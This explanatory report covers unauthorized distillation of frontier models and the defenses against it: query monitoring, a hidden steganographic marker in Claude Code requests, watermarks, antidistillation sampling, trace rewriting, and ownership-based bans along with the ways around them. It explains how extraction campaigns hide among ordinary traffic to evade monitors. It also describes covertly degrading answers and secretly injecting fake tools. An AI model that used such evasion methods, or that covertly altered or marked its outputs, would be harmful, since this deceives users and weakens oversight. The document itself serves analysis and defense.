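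Shared records would also make each provider's own flags more reliable. In the invented example, suppose a competitor shares the payment and network details of a campaign it has confirmed, and these match 1,000 of the provider's million accounts, including 50 of the 100 distillers. Applied only to these accounts, the same detector flags about 48 distillers and 10 other customers, so about 83% of its flags are correct. The flags are more reliable because distillers are now 1 in 20 of the accounts examined instead of 1 in 10,000.

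Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. SecureWorld points out that competing companies have no established mechanism for sharing on the scale the agencies' advisory recommends. The agencies did not specify who should organize this sharing or what legal protection participants would need. Customers could also lose access to several companies' services if one company shares a mistaken flag.

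### What monitoring cannot see

According to *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, a distillation campaign that relays real users' requests may have the same statistical properties as ordinary use, in which case no monitor that sees only prompts could separate the two. Moonshot allegedly did something like this when it forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude. Anthropic still identified that traffic, so it presumably relied on account or network data as well as the prompts.

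A campaign that needs unusual prompts can try to hide them among ordinary ones. The same paper derives a square-root law for the capacity of the hardest-to-detect campaign. Such laws arise because random variation in traffic grows with the square root of its volume, so hiding twice as many unusual requests takes about four times as much ordinary traffic. Hiding is therefore possible but becomes expensive for a large campaign. None of the detectors in the paper's experiments caught the hardest case.

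A developer can also avoid the provider by buying other people's conversations with the model, as SenseTime allegedly did. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this route as elusive, whereas direct collection may be fairly easy to stop.

### The hidden marker in Claude Code

In 2026 Anthropic tried another approach, hiding a marker in requests from Claude Code, its programming tool. A web developer writing as Thereallo found the marker and described it on June 30 in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (2026).

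Claude Code marked some requests by changing how it wrote the current date in its instructions to the model. It did this only if the user had set the tool to send requests to an address other than Anthropic's, as a reseller's customers might. In that case, it checked whether the address was on a list of Chinese companies, resellers and similar services, and whether it contained the name of a Chinese AI developer, such as "deepseek" or "zhipu". It recorded the two results by using one of four almost identical apostrophes in "Today's date". If the computer was set to a Chinese time zone, it also wrote the date with slashes instead of hyphens.

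The sentence looked normal to readers but encoded the answers to three yes-or-no questions. Thereallo assumed that Anthropic's servers read the answers. The method could help detect requests sent through transfer stations, because a mark inside the prompt could remain there when a reseller forwarded the request through its own account.

Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, said the company had added the code in March as an "experiment" to prevent abuse by unauthorized resellers and protect against distillation (Belanger, 2026, *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance*). He also said Anthropic had since introduced stronger measures and had been meaning to remove the marker. The company removed it soon after Thereallo's post.

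Thereallo thought the marker's purpose made sense and did not consider it malicious, but objected to the secrecy. Claude Code can read a user's files and run commands, so its users have to trust it. Anthropic could have sent the same information openly and documented it. Thereallo argued that hiding it made the company's other privacy promises harder to believe. Malwarebytes, a security company, said that users expect bugs and perhaps some data collection from such a tool, but not a hidden channel. That week, Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code at work, citing "back-door risks".

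Thereallo found this marker by inspecting the program on an ordinary computer, and a large AI company could have done the same. This weakens the argument for secrecy, which is that a distiller can remove a signal more easily once it knows about it. The marker was also easy to defeat. Once distillers had done so, it would mostly have identified people with legitimate reasons for an unusual setup, such as employees whose company routes its AI traffic through an internal server. Even an accurate mark showed only where a request had traveled, not whether anyone intended to train on the answer.

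### Models that call themselves ChatGPT or Claude

Once a rival's model is public, the simplest test is to ask the model who made it. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) calls a wrong answer "self-identification confusion", one of several ways a model can confuse itself with another.

*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) tested models with prompts designed to break their usual account of themselves. Under the study's strict measure, 32% of the samples from Qwen-Max-0919, one of Alibaba's models, were answers related to Claude. The model often refused to play a role and then said it was Claude. The researchers concluded that it had absorbed a significant part of Claude's safety training. Refusing and then claiming to be Claude is more specific evidence of distillation than the name alone, but the model could also have picked up this behavior from Claude transcripts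 posted online.

The identity test can produce both false positives and false negatives. Microsoft's Phi-4 did not have the highest score on the same study's test, even though its developers openly designed it to learn from GPT. A developer can also delete the teacher's name from the training data, or train the student to identify itself correctly, without removing any of the skills the student learned.

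Models that nobody accuses of taking part in these campaigns also commonly name the wrong developer. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models did so at least once. OpenAI was the most frequent wrong answer, and the 11 included models from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and Mistral in France. In *STEMMA* (2026), models that named the wrong developer mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. As with DeepSeek's V3, these answers may come from text on the public web.

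A wrong name is therefore a reason to investigate. It would be strong evidence of unauthorized distillation only if models trained that way gave wrong names much more often than models trained on the public web, and these studies do not show that they do.

### Watermarks that survive training

A provider can make distillation easier to detect by watermarking its model's text, which slightly changes how the model chooses words. At each step, a secret key and the preceding few tokens determine a score for every possible next token, and the provider's software favors tokens with high scores. Readers don't notice the change, but someone with the key can check whether the text contains more high-scoring tokens than chance would produce.

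*TextSeal* (2026) calls a watermark "radioactive" if a model trained on the marked text picks up a detectable preference for tokens that the watermark scores highly. To test a student model, the researchers gave it the training text up to each position, recorded its most likely next token, and checked whether these predictions favored high-scoring tokens. They counted each short sequence of preceding tokens only once per text, because when a sequence repeats, the student might copy a high-scoring token from earlier in the text without having learned the preference.

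The preference can be tiny if the test is long enough. As an invented example, suppose the key favors half of all tokens, and the student chooses a favored one 51% of the time instead of 50%. Over $n$ predictions, the difference in standard errors is

$$z = \frac{0.51 - 0.50}{\sqrt{0.25/n}}.$$

With 1,000 predictions, $z$ is 0.63, and an innocent student would do at least as well about a quarter of the time. With 100,000 predictions, $z$ is 6.3, and that probability is below one in a billion.

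All three watermarks in the *TextSeal* experiments passed to the student, with results far beyond the detection threshold. This test requires the student's own predictions, which anyone can obtain from an open-weight model. For models that return only text, *Watermark Basins* (2026) describes an earlier method, which counts favored tokens in the model's answers, and proposes a new one.

A mark can even pass to a student that never sees the teacher's text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the teacher gave only numerical scores to other models' answers. By scoring certain answer forms and solution strategies slightly higher, it taught the student to prefer them too. This could matter for campaigns like DeepSeek's, which allegedly used Claude to grade answers. The mark remained detectable after further training on other data, but training aimed at removing it weakened it more.

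Anthropic now watermarks some of Claude's text for a different reason, to comply with an EU law on marking AI-generated content. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark applies worldwide to supported Claude models launched in the EU from August 2, 2026, and covers text from the API and Claude Code. The company was still working on support for older models. The distillation campaigns Anthropic has reported took place earlier, so the answers they collected probably lack this watermark. A watermark meant to identify AI text also won't necessarily carry over to a student model trained on that text, though the *TextSeal* results suggest it might.

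Even a clear positive result would show only that the student had learned from marked text, not how the developer obtained it. Honest customers will publish marked answers from Claude, and other companies will collect them from the web.

### Comparison with shadow models

A test that works without watermarks compares the suspect model with "shadow models" whose training history the investigator knows. In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B as the teacher and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B as the starting point for all suspects and shadows. They fine-tuned 50 shadows on the teacher's reasoning and 50 on reference answers, each using a random half of the same 500 questions.

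They then gave every model the teacher's reasoning and measured how well it predicted each next token. A model that has learned from this reasoning should predict it better. For each question $i$, they fitted one normal distribution to the scores of the distilled shadows and another to those of the independent shadows. If the suspect's score is $g_i$, the evidence from that question is

$$\lambda_i = \log \frac{p(g_i \mid \text{distilled shadows})}{p(g_i \mid \text{independent shadows})},$$

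and the total over all questions is $\Lambda = \sum_i \lambda_i$.

Individual questions only weakly separated distilled models from independent ones, scoring 0.64 to 0.67 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Total scores separated the two groups perfectly. Adding weak evidence can work this well because the gap between the groups grows faster than the random variation. Suppose, for illustration, that distilled models score half a standard deviation higher on each question. On one question, a randomly chosen distilled model beats an independent one 64% of the time. If the questions are statistically independent, then over 500 of them the average gap in total score grows to 250 standard deviations of a single question, while the random variation grows only to $\sqrt{500} \approx 22$. This puts the groups 11 standard deviations apart.

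To say how surprising a suspect's total would be for an innocent model, Chen and Du compared it with the $M$ independent shadows:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of independent shadows that score at least as high}}{M+1}.$$

If none of the 50 shadows scores as high as the suspect, $p$ is $1/51$, or just under 0.02. At that threshold, the test caught every distilled suspect and flagged no independent one. The method still worked when the researchers trained suspects on paraphrases of the teacher's reasoning, but those suspects moved closer to the independent group. Because this part of the study used only 20 shadows, its lowest possible $p$ was $1/21$, or just under 0.05.

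An accusation against a large company would need stricter proof. To reach a $p$ of 0.001, an investigator would need at least 999 independent shadows, each fine-tuned from a suitable base model. Chen and Du acknowledge that making the shadows could be expensive for frontier models. They also assumed that the suspect and the shadows were trained the same way, but an outsider would rarely know how the suspect was trained. A model like Kimi K3 goes through long reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, which could weaken the traces of the teacher's reasoning or make the reasoning of independent models resemble the teacher's. The study used only one teacher, so it gives little evidence on whether the test could distinguish a student of Claude from a student of GPT.

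The test also assumes that its questions appeared in the suspect model's training data. A provider could take these questions from the logs of accounts it had already linked to the model's developer. If the model had open weights, the provider could also obtain the token probabilities without the developer's help. A positive result would then connect specific queries to a specific finished model, which neither the logs nor a model's misidentifying itself can do alone. If the developer bought its transcripts from third parties unknown to the provider, the provider would not know which logs to use.

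## Can answers be made less useful for training?

A provider that cannot block every distiller can still try to make the answers they collect less useful for training. It can withhold part of the output, or alter the text so that a student model learns less from it while it stays nearly as useful to human readers.

### Hidden and summarized reasoning

The simplest defense is to withhold the reasoning trace and return a summary, as Anthropic does. OpenAI does the same for its o-series reasoning models, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026). If a model computed the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the summary might include only that it divided repeatedly until the remainder was zero. A reader would still understand the approach, but a student model could no longer train on each division and remainder.

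Libon and colleagues report that source code leaked from Claude Code in March 2026 revealed two further measures. One summarizes the reasoning Claude writes between tool uses. The other secretly adds descriptions of nonexistent tools to the hidden instructions, which could contaminate training data taken from recorded sessions.

Summaries can make answers harder for honest users to check. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) warn in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that summaries can introduce false statements and obscure key logical steps. Summaries also leave the final answer unchanged. In agent work, that answer includes the code and commands, which are much of what a distiller wants.

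Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction*, describes this as a drop in suspected reasoning extraction. The estimate can cover only the distillers Anthropic recognizes, and it measures how much data they collect, not how well the models trained on it perform. What remains could still be large. A 99% cut to the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would leave about 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1.

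### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to show a model's full reasoning while making it less useful as training data. The method changes how the teacher model chooses each token, favoring tokens that would worsen the performance of a student model trained on them.

The provider doesn't know which student a distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. Let $\theta_P$ be the proxy's weights and $\ell(\theta_P)$ its loss on a set of problems, which is higher when the proxy does worse. If the proxy takes one training step of size $\eta$ on a possible next token $x$, its loss changes by

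$$\Delta(x) = \ell\big(\theta_P + \eta\,\nabla \log p(x \mid x_{1:t};\theta_P)\big) - \ell(\theta_P),$$

where $x_{1:t}$ is the text so far. A positive $\Delta$ means that learning this token makes the proxy worse. But calculating it separately for every token in the vocabulary, at every step of the answer, would take far too long.

Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. For a very small training step,

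$$\frac{\Delta(x)}{\eta} \approx \nabla \ell(\theta_P)\cdot\nabla \log p(x \mid x_{1:t};\theta_P).$$

This product has the same value in either order, so the provider can start from the other end. It makes a second copy of the proxy and shifts its weights slightly in the direction that increases the loss. It then compares the two copies' probabilities for each token:

$$\widehat{\Delta}(x) = \frac{\log p(x \mid x_{1:t};\theta_P + \epsilon\nabla\ell(\theta_P)) - \log p(x \mid x_{1:t};\theta_P)}{\epsilon}.$$

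Here $\epsilon$ is the size of the shift. A token counts as harmful if the slightly worse proxy is more likely to generate it. The provider can score the whole vocabulary by running the small proxy only twice per step.

The teacher then draws its next token according to

$$x_{t+1} \sim \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\frac{\log p(\cdot \mid x_{1:t};\theta_T)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\widehat{\Delta}(\cdot \mid x_{1:t})\right).$$

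The first term contains the teacher's ordinary probabilities, where $\theta_T$ is the teacher's weights and $\tau$ is the temperature. The second adds the harm scores, and $\lambda$ sets how much they count. $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If $\lambda$ is 0, the teacher generates text as usual.

In the tablets example, suppose that $\lambda\widehat{\Delta}$ is −0.5 for "water", 0.5 for "milk" and 0 for "juice", at a temperature of 1.

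| Next word | Ordinary probability | With the defense | With $\lambda$ four times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| milk | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| juice | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

At the lower setting, the teacher writes "milk" more often, but its text remains plausible. At the higher setting, it almost always picks a word it would normally choose a quarter of the time. Many such choices in a row can make a calculation go wrong.

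In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter teacher solved mathematics problems and a 3-billion-parameter Llama student learned from its traces. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the proxy, the defense could push the student's accuracy below its level before distillation while the teacher still got 70% of its answers right. When Savani and colleagues raised the sampling temperature instead, the teacher's accuracy had to fall to 20% to have the same effect on the student.

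The method is therefore much better than adding randomness, but it still makes the teacher considerably less accurate. Libon and colleagues put the student's loss of accuracy at about 40% when the teacher's is 20%. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% relative loss would probably be too much for a commercial service.

Accuracy scores also understate how much a defense damages the teacher's text. In one of Savani and colleagues' examples, the teacher had to calculate a painter's monthly sales. Its reasoning contained strings of the word "fiber" and an apology that its main role was to provide "XML-RPC requests", but its final answer, $1,200, was correct. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that tests of a defense should measure whether the reasoning is still fluent and usable, as well as whether the answer is correct.

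### Retraining the teacher and rewriting its traces

*DOGe* (defensive output generation; Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) builds the defense into the teacher by retraining only its last layer, which turns the model's internal activity into a score for each token. The training keeps the final answers correct but makes the reasoning before them hard for several proxy students to predict.

Their measure of the gap between teacher and proxy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

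$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{p_k},$$

where $q_k$ is the teacher's probability for token $k$ and $p_k$ the proxy's. In the original tablets example, the student's loss was 0.95 and the lowest it could reach was 0.75, so the divergence was 0.20. Distillation trains the student to close this gap, while DOGe trains the teacher to widen it.

In a test of DOGe with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and a 1-billion-parameter Llama student, the retrained teacher did as well as before or better, while the student's accuracy fell sharply. In a later comparison, reported in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) found that DOGe significantly reduced the teacher's accuracy too. DOGe can also make the reasoning hard to follow. In an example from Hartman and colleagues, a problem about saving money includes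 the phrase "savings account vertical straight line".

Ma and colleagues leave the teacher model unchanged and have a second model rewrite each trace before the user sees it. The second model must keep the answer and the general meaning but make the text less useful for training. To find the best instruction for this, they had another model propose candidates, trained proxy students on traces rewritten under each one, and favored the instructions that reduced the students' performance most.

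Training on the spoiled reasoning cut students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, to below 20% on two sets of mathematics problems. Stronger students lost more accuracy than weaker ones, perhaps because they learned the spoiled reasoning more thoroughly. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on one set and 22% on the other, because the rewriting model corrected some of the teacher's mistakes.

That last result probably would not hold for a frontier provider. The rewriting model had about 120 billion parameters and the teacher only 7 billion, so we would expect it to catch the teacher's errors. Anthropic has no comparably stronger model to check its best one, and a weaker rewriter could introduce errors. The provider would also have to pay for a second model to process every trace.

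Hartman and colleagues try to make the changes less noticeable by deleting a few sentences instead of altering words throughout. They target sentences that strongly influence the rest of the reasoning, starting with those in which the model plans, expresses doubt or checks itself. The calculations and the final answer mostly remain, so a reader can still follow the solution, but the trace shows less of how the teacher model chose its next steps. Student models trained on the shortened traces did worse than those trained on the originals.

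### Secretly altering answers for suspected distillers

A provider could limit the harm to honest customers by altering only the answers it sends to accounts it suspects of distillation. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI list this as one of three immediate actions for US companies, recommending that they "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillation attempts to make the campaigns less useful. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, reports that the agencies want providers to do this in high-confidence cases, without telling the user.

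Secrecy is useful because a banned distiller opens another account, while one that doesn't know its answers have been slightly degraded may keep paying for them and train on them.

Honest users whom the provider wrongly flags would also receive worse answers without being told. In the earlier invented example, two unrelated signals flagged 90 distillers and 100 other customers. If the alteration lowered accuracy from 90% to 70%, those 100 customers would get three times as many wrong answers. A customer who loses an account can complain or switch to another provider, but one who receives subtly wrong code may put it into a product. Even customers who were never flagged would have reason to trust their answers less, since they could not know whether they had been flagged.

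Spoiling only the reasoning would harm honest customers less, because they would still get the right result. This works for a mathematics problem with a short final answer. It is much harder for a programming agent, because the code the customer wants is also what the student model is trained on.

Distillers may also be better than honest customers at noticing the change. The agencies say the Chinese companies use sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures. A small business that asks Claude for a spreadsheet formula probably has no such checks. The harm could therefore fall mainly on people flagged by mistake, unless the provider's detection is very accurate.

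### Why results depend on what the distiller has

Researchers usually test these defenses against a distiller that sends each question once and trains on whatever comes back. Libon and colleagues argue that a claim of protection means little unless it specifies three things about the distiller:

- The query budget is the number of requests it can send.
- The data budget is the number of different questions it has.
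- The interface profile is what the provider's service lets it do and see, such as whether it receives full reasoning or a summary.

The two budgets differ because good questions are hard to write in large numbers, whereas repeating a request requires only money and access. A distiller with more requests than questions can repeat a question whenever the answer is wrong.

Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with 5,231 school mathematics questions and the same models as Savani and colleagues. They used five strengths of the defense, all of which left the teacher with at least 70% accuracy.

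| What the distiller can do | How well the student learns |
|---|---|
| Ask each question once and use the answers as they are | At the stronger settings, worse than with no distillation |
| Ask each question once, then clean up the text | Better than with no distillation at all five settings |
| Send at least twice as many requests as it has questions, and clean up the text | Almost as well as from an undefended teacher at the three weakest settings |
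| Send up to four times as many requests, clean up the text and choose how each answer begins | Almost as well as from an undefended teacher at all five settings |

The defense was the same in every row. The first row would suggest that it works, and the last that it is nearly useless.

Libon and colleagues also propose a way to set a fair query budget. If a defense makes the teacher less accurate, honest users will have to repeat some requests, so a test should allow the distiller at least as many requests as those users would need. If the teacher has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, a user needs $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$ attempts per question on average, or about 7,470 requests for 5,231 questions. A stronger defense lowers accuracy further, which increases the distiller's budget. With budgets set this way, the student recovered almost completely at the stronger defense settings.

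The last row of the table depends on a feature that lets users write the beginning of the model's answer. DeepSeek offers it, while Anthropic removed it from Claude starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A provider could therefore strengthen or ruin the defense by changing this seemingly minor feature. Libon and colleagues consider an overrated defense worse than none, because it can give a provider false confidence and discourage work on better protection.

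The reported campaigns look more like the lower rows of the table than the first row. A company with almost 25,000 accounts can repeat its questions many times, and it has staff to inspect and clean the results. In September 2026, Javaheri and colleagues found that further training can undo much of the protection these defenses seem to provide.

### What teaches a person also teaches a model

Altered text works as a defense only because people and student models use it differently. A person can skip stray words added to an answer, while a student model learns to write them too. The defense fails if the distiller removes those words before training, and changes subtle enough to escape removal may not harm the student much.

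Distillers also need more answers than ordinary users do, such as thousands of proofs where a mathematician may need only one good one. Javaheri and colleagues therefore see more promise in defenses that consider many related requests together, though distillers make this difficult by spreading requests over many accounts. Hartman and colleagues mention one such proposal, which links the random choices behind answers to similar prompts from different accounts. Each user would notice nothing unusual, but a distiller that sent similar prompts from a thousand accounts should get less varied answers.

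A provider can refuse outright in a narrow field, as Anthropic does with advanced hacking, if it is willing to turn away some honest users. It cannot do this for mathematics or ordinary programming, which are what most customers pay for. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a researcher and a distiller who both ask for the proof of a theorem. Leaving out steps gives the researcher a worse proof, but including them gives the distiller a proof that can teach a student model how to solve the problem.

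## Does barring Chinese-controlled entities work?

A provider can't easily make its answers useless for training without also making them worse for customers, so it may prefer not to sell to likely distillers. The major US companies refuse users in certain places. Anthropic also refuses companies under Chinese control, wherever they operate.

### What the rules forbid

OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in mainland China, and in July 2024 it began blocking API requests from there. The block depends on location, so a Chinese company could still set up a subsidiary in Singapore and buy access as a Singaporean customer.

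Anthropic banned that workaround in September 2025. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* bars organizations controlled, through their ownership, from places where Anthropic does not offer Claude. This includes any entity in which companies based in those places own more than 50%, directly or indirectly. The ban also applies to Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

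Anthropic said it barred Chinese-controlled entities because Chinese companies can hardly resist their legal duty to assist the state, wherever they operate. The rule therefore applies equally to a state-owned arms maker and a private game studio. Anthropic also warned that subsidiaries could distill Claude to improve their parent companies' AI.

Anthropic's terms already prohibited that kind of distillation. Its contract for customers on Google's cloud forbade them to train competing models on Claude without approval (Anthropic, 2024). But to enforce such a clause, Anthropic has to find out what a customer did with Claude's answers on the customer's own machines. Under the ownership rule, it can refuse a customer without knowing this, as long as it knows who owns the customer.

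Anthropic's latest usage policy took effect on November 12, 2026, and several Russian outlets reported a new ban. The newspaper Kommersant said in *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) that Anthropic had tightened its rules for companies under Russian control, including those that use Claude through cloud platforms. But Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) found that the November list of supported regions was identical to the one from May. Anthropic wrote in *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that most of its changes clarified existing rules.

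According to Meduza's summary, the rules exclude anyone physically in an unsupported region, companies registered there (including their employees abroad), and any company in which people or organizations from such a region hold a controlling stake.

Enforcement changed more than the rules did. Anthropic began checking some users' identities in April 2026. The checks require a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, according to its help page *Identity verification on Claude*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that unauthorized resale or access from an unsupported region can lead to a check. Anthropic told journalists in June that the checks affected only a small subset of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users*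 (2026).

A passport is poor evidence of whether someone may use Claude, because it does not show where the holder lives, who employs them or who owns the employer. Under Anthropic's rules, a Chinese citizen who lives in Singapore and works for a Singaporean bank may use Claude, while a Singaporean who works for Alibaba may not. The identity checks also leave out business subscriptions, because the privacy policy behind them covers only consumer plans, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*. To apply the ownership rule to a business, Anthropic needs reliable company records.

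### An ownership example

Suppose a company in Shenzhen called Lantern wants to train a language model on Claude's answers. It has a wholly owned subsidiary in Singapore and a 30% stake in a German software company, whose German founders own the rest. Lantern also knows a reseller in Singapore that has no Chinese shareholders.

| Who buys access | Chinese ownership | Do the rules allow it? | What Anthropic would have to find out |
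|---|---|---|---|
| Lantern's Singapore subsidiary | 100% | No | Who the parent company is |
| The German company | 30% | Yes, unless Lantern controls it in some other way | Whether Lantern has special voting rights |
| The German company, after another Chinese company buys 25% from the founders | 55% | Probably not | Who all the shareholders are |
| The Singaporean reseller | 0% | Yes for its own use, but it may not pass access on to Lantern | Who its customers are |

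A majority-ownership test works well for the subsidiary if the company registers under its real name. How the test applies to the German company with two Chinese shareholders is less clear. Together they own more than half, but they may be rivals, and neither can run the company alone.

Chains of companies are also hard to judge. Suppose Lantern sells 40% of its Singapore subsidiary to local investors, and the subsidiary then buys 60% of a Dutch company. Multiplying the stakes gives Lantern

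$$0.60 \times 0.60 = 36\%$$

of the Dutch company, which is less than half. But Lantern has a majority in the subsidiary, and the subsidiary has a majority in the Dutch company, so Lantern can decide what both of them do. Anthropic's announcement gives no formula for indirect ownership. Since the rule is about control, the Dutch company would presumably be ineligible.

The reseller matters most for distillation. It passes any ownership test, and Lantern never appears among Anthropic's customers. The German company could also legally buy access to Claude and then send Lantern a million answers in a single file. That would break Anthropic's terms, but a check of the company's shareholders would not reveal it. An ownership ban would also cut off a Chinese-owned hotel chain in Thailand that has no interest in training a model.

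### What Google, Microsoft and the cloud platforms do

The other major US providers have mostly restricted access by location. Google does not offer its Gemini API in mainland China. When OpenAI began its block in 2024, Microsoft kept offering OpenAI's models to eligible business customers in China through its Azure cloud.

In July 2026 Anthropic called itself "the only frontier AI company" that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies, including subsidiaries incorporated abroad (The News International, *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI*, 2026). If this is accurate, Lantern's Singapore subsidiary could have bought GPT or Gemini openly that month, as long as it didn't use them to train a competing model. One company's ownership rule is therefore a limited obstacle to a developer that can distill models from several providers. US agencies accuse all six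 companies in their September advisory of distilling models from at least two US providers.

OpenAI has since tightened its control over resellers by requiring its approval, from November 20, for services that give users direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Unlike an ownership test, this rule addresses the Singaporean reseller in the example, but it depends on OpenAI recognizing resellers that present themselves as ordinary customers.

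Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude on their own clouds, where Anthropic's restrictions still apply. The 2024 contract for Google's cloud limited customers and their users to the countries Anthropic supports, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) covers people who reach Claude through cloud providers or authorized resellers. But the cloud company signs up the customer and collects the payment, so it can usually find out who owns the customer more easily than Anthropic can. The ownership rule works on these platforms only if the cloud companies check ownership as carefully as Anthropic would.

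### How Chinese companies got in anyway

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that several large Chinese companies were using Claude despite the ban. According to The News International's summary, the payments company Ant had access to Claude Code through "workarounds". ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reimbursed engineers for personal Claude subscriptions used through VPNs, which make a connection appear to come from another country. Other companies used foreign subsidiaries to reach Claude through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Anthropic was trying to shut down transfer stations.

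These accounts came from anonymous sources, but Anthropic's own disclosures support the general picture. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarizes the risks the company described to investors. Anthropic acknowledged that third parties had circumvented its controls and that its compliance measures had not always been effective. These disclosures are stronger evidence than an ordinary press statement because a company can face legal claims if it misleads investors about such risks.

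Much of this use may have been unrelated to distillation. An engineer at ByteDance who asks Claude to fix a program breaks Anthropic's rules but may not be collecting training data. Neither ByteDance nor Ant is among the companies that Anthropic or the US agencies publicly accused of distillation in September. The reports are therefore better evidence that people get around the ban than that this use helped train Chinese models.

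Each workaround also needs a different remedy. An ownership check does nothing about an engineer's personal subscription, because no company appears on the account. An identity check might help there, but not with a subsidiary that holds a business contract through Azure.

*Claude封号简史* (Yuan, 2026), a history of Claude account bans, describes a Wired investigation from June that found Claude accounts for sale on the Chinese shopping sites Taobao and Xianyu and on the messaging service Telegram. After Anthropic introduced identity checks, some Telegram sellers began advertising accounts that had already passed them.

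A check that people can buy their way past may still make distillation more expensive. As an invented example, suppose a verified account costs $50. In the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in June, almost 25,000 accounts produced 28.8 million exchanges, or about 1,150 each. The accounts would then have cost

$$25{,}000 \times \$50 = \$1.25 \text{ million},$$

or about 4 cents per exchange, which a company of Alibaba's size could easily afford. If Anthropic had banned each account after 100 exchanges, the same campaign would have needed 288,000 accounts at a cost of $14.4 million. The check therefore matters much more if bans come quickly. Yuan reports that Anthropic banned some accounts less than two hours after they began distilling. A student in Beijing, on the other hand, would notice the $50 immediately.

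The largest campaigns Anthropic has counted took place in mid-2026, months after it introduced the ownership rule, so the rule did not stop determined companies. They used fraudulent accounts to hide their ownership, which Anthropic has to know to apply the rule. But without the rule, Alibaba could have bought access openly through a foreign subsidiary, perhaps in larger volumes and at a business discount. The rule probably raised Alibaba's costs by forcing it to use false accounts, and it gave Anthropic a reason to close those accounts as soon as it found them. Nobody has published an estimate of how much distillation the rule prevented.

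### Bans and appeals

Anthropic reports that it banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), then 1.45 million in the second half and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), a more than sixteenfold increase in a year.

These totals cover every kind of violation, including fraud, use by children and use from unsupported regions. A ban on someone in China may officially be for a reason other than location. Yuan describes a user there who had kept an account for over a year, at first writing only in English to avoid attention. Anthropic closed the account because its system classified the user as under 18.

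Distillers seem to hold a tiny share of the accounts Anthropic has banned. According to Yuan, Anthropic said in October that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation. Even 100,000 would be less than 1% of the accounts it banned in the first half of the year. The growth in bans is therefore almost no evidence of whether Anthropic is keeping Chinese developers out.

Appeals give some idea of how often Anthropic bans accounts by mistake. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, which is 10.6% of appeals but only 0.4% of bans. If 10.6% of all bans were wrong, Anthropic wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The true share is probably lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, and someone who runs thousands of false accounts may open new ones instead of appealing. But some innocent users give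 up without appealing, so 0.4% is a poor estimate too.

Some successful appeals reversed bans that were not mistakes. Yuan describes an appeal template that Chinese users shared in 2024, in which the writer posed as an American who had used Claude through a proxy while on a business trip to China. One user reported that a similar letter had restored an old account. Others got their accounts back after writing a single sentence, while some waited months for an answer. Anthropic has said that its classifier for certain kinds of distillation requests wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests, but that figure does not show how many people the company wrongly banned.

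### What the bans cost Anthropic

Customers that Anthropic identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms generated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) takes this figure from the company's amended share-sale filing of November 2. Revenue for the period was $33.242 billion, so these customers paid between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion.

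Yuan assumes that Chinese users contributed a considerable part of this money. That may be true, but the figure covers all violations and has no breakdown by country. It could overstate sales to Chinese-controlled customers because it includes violators in other countries, or understate them because it omits customers Anthropic never identified. The figure is also not a forecast of lost sales. Anthropic told investors that stricter enforcement might reduce revenue and growth, but that it could not predict when or by how much.

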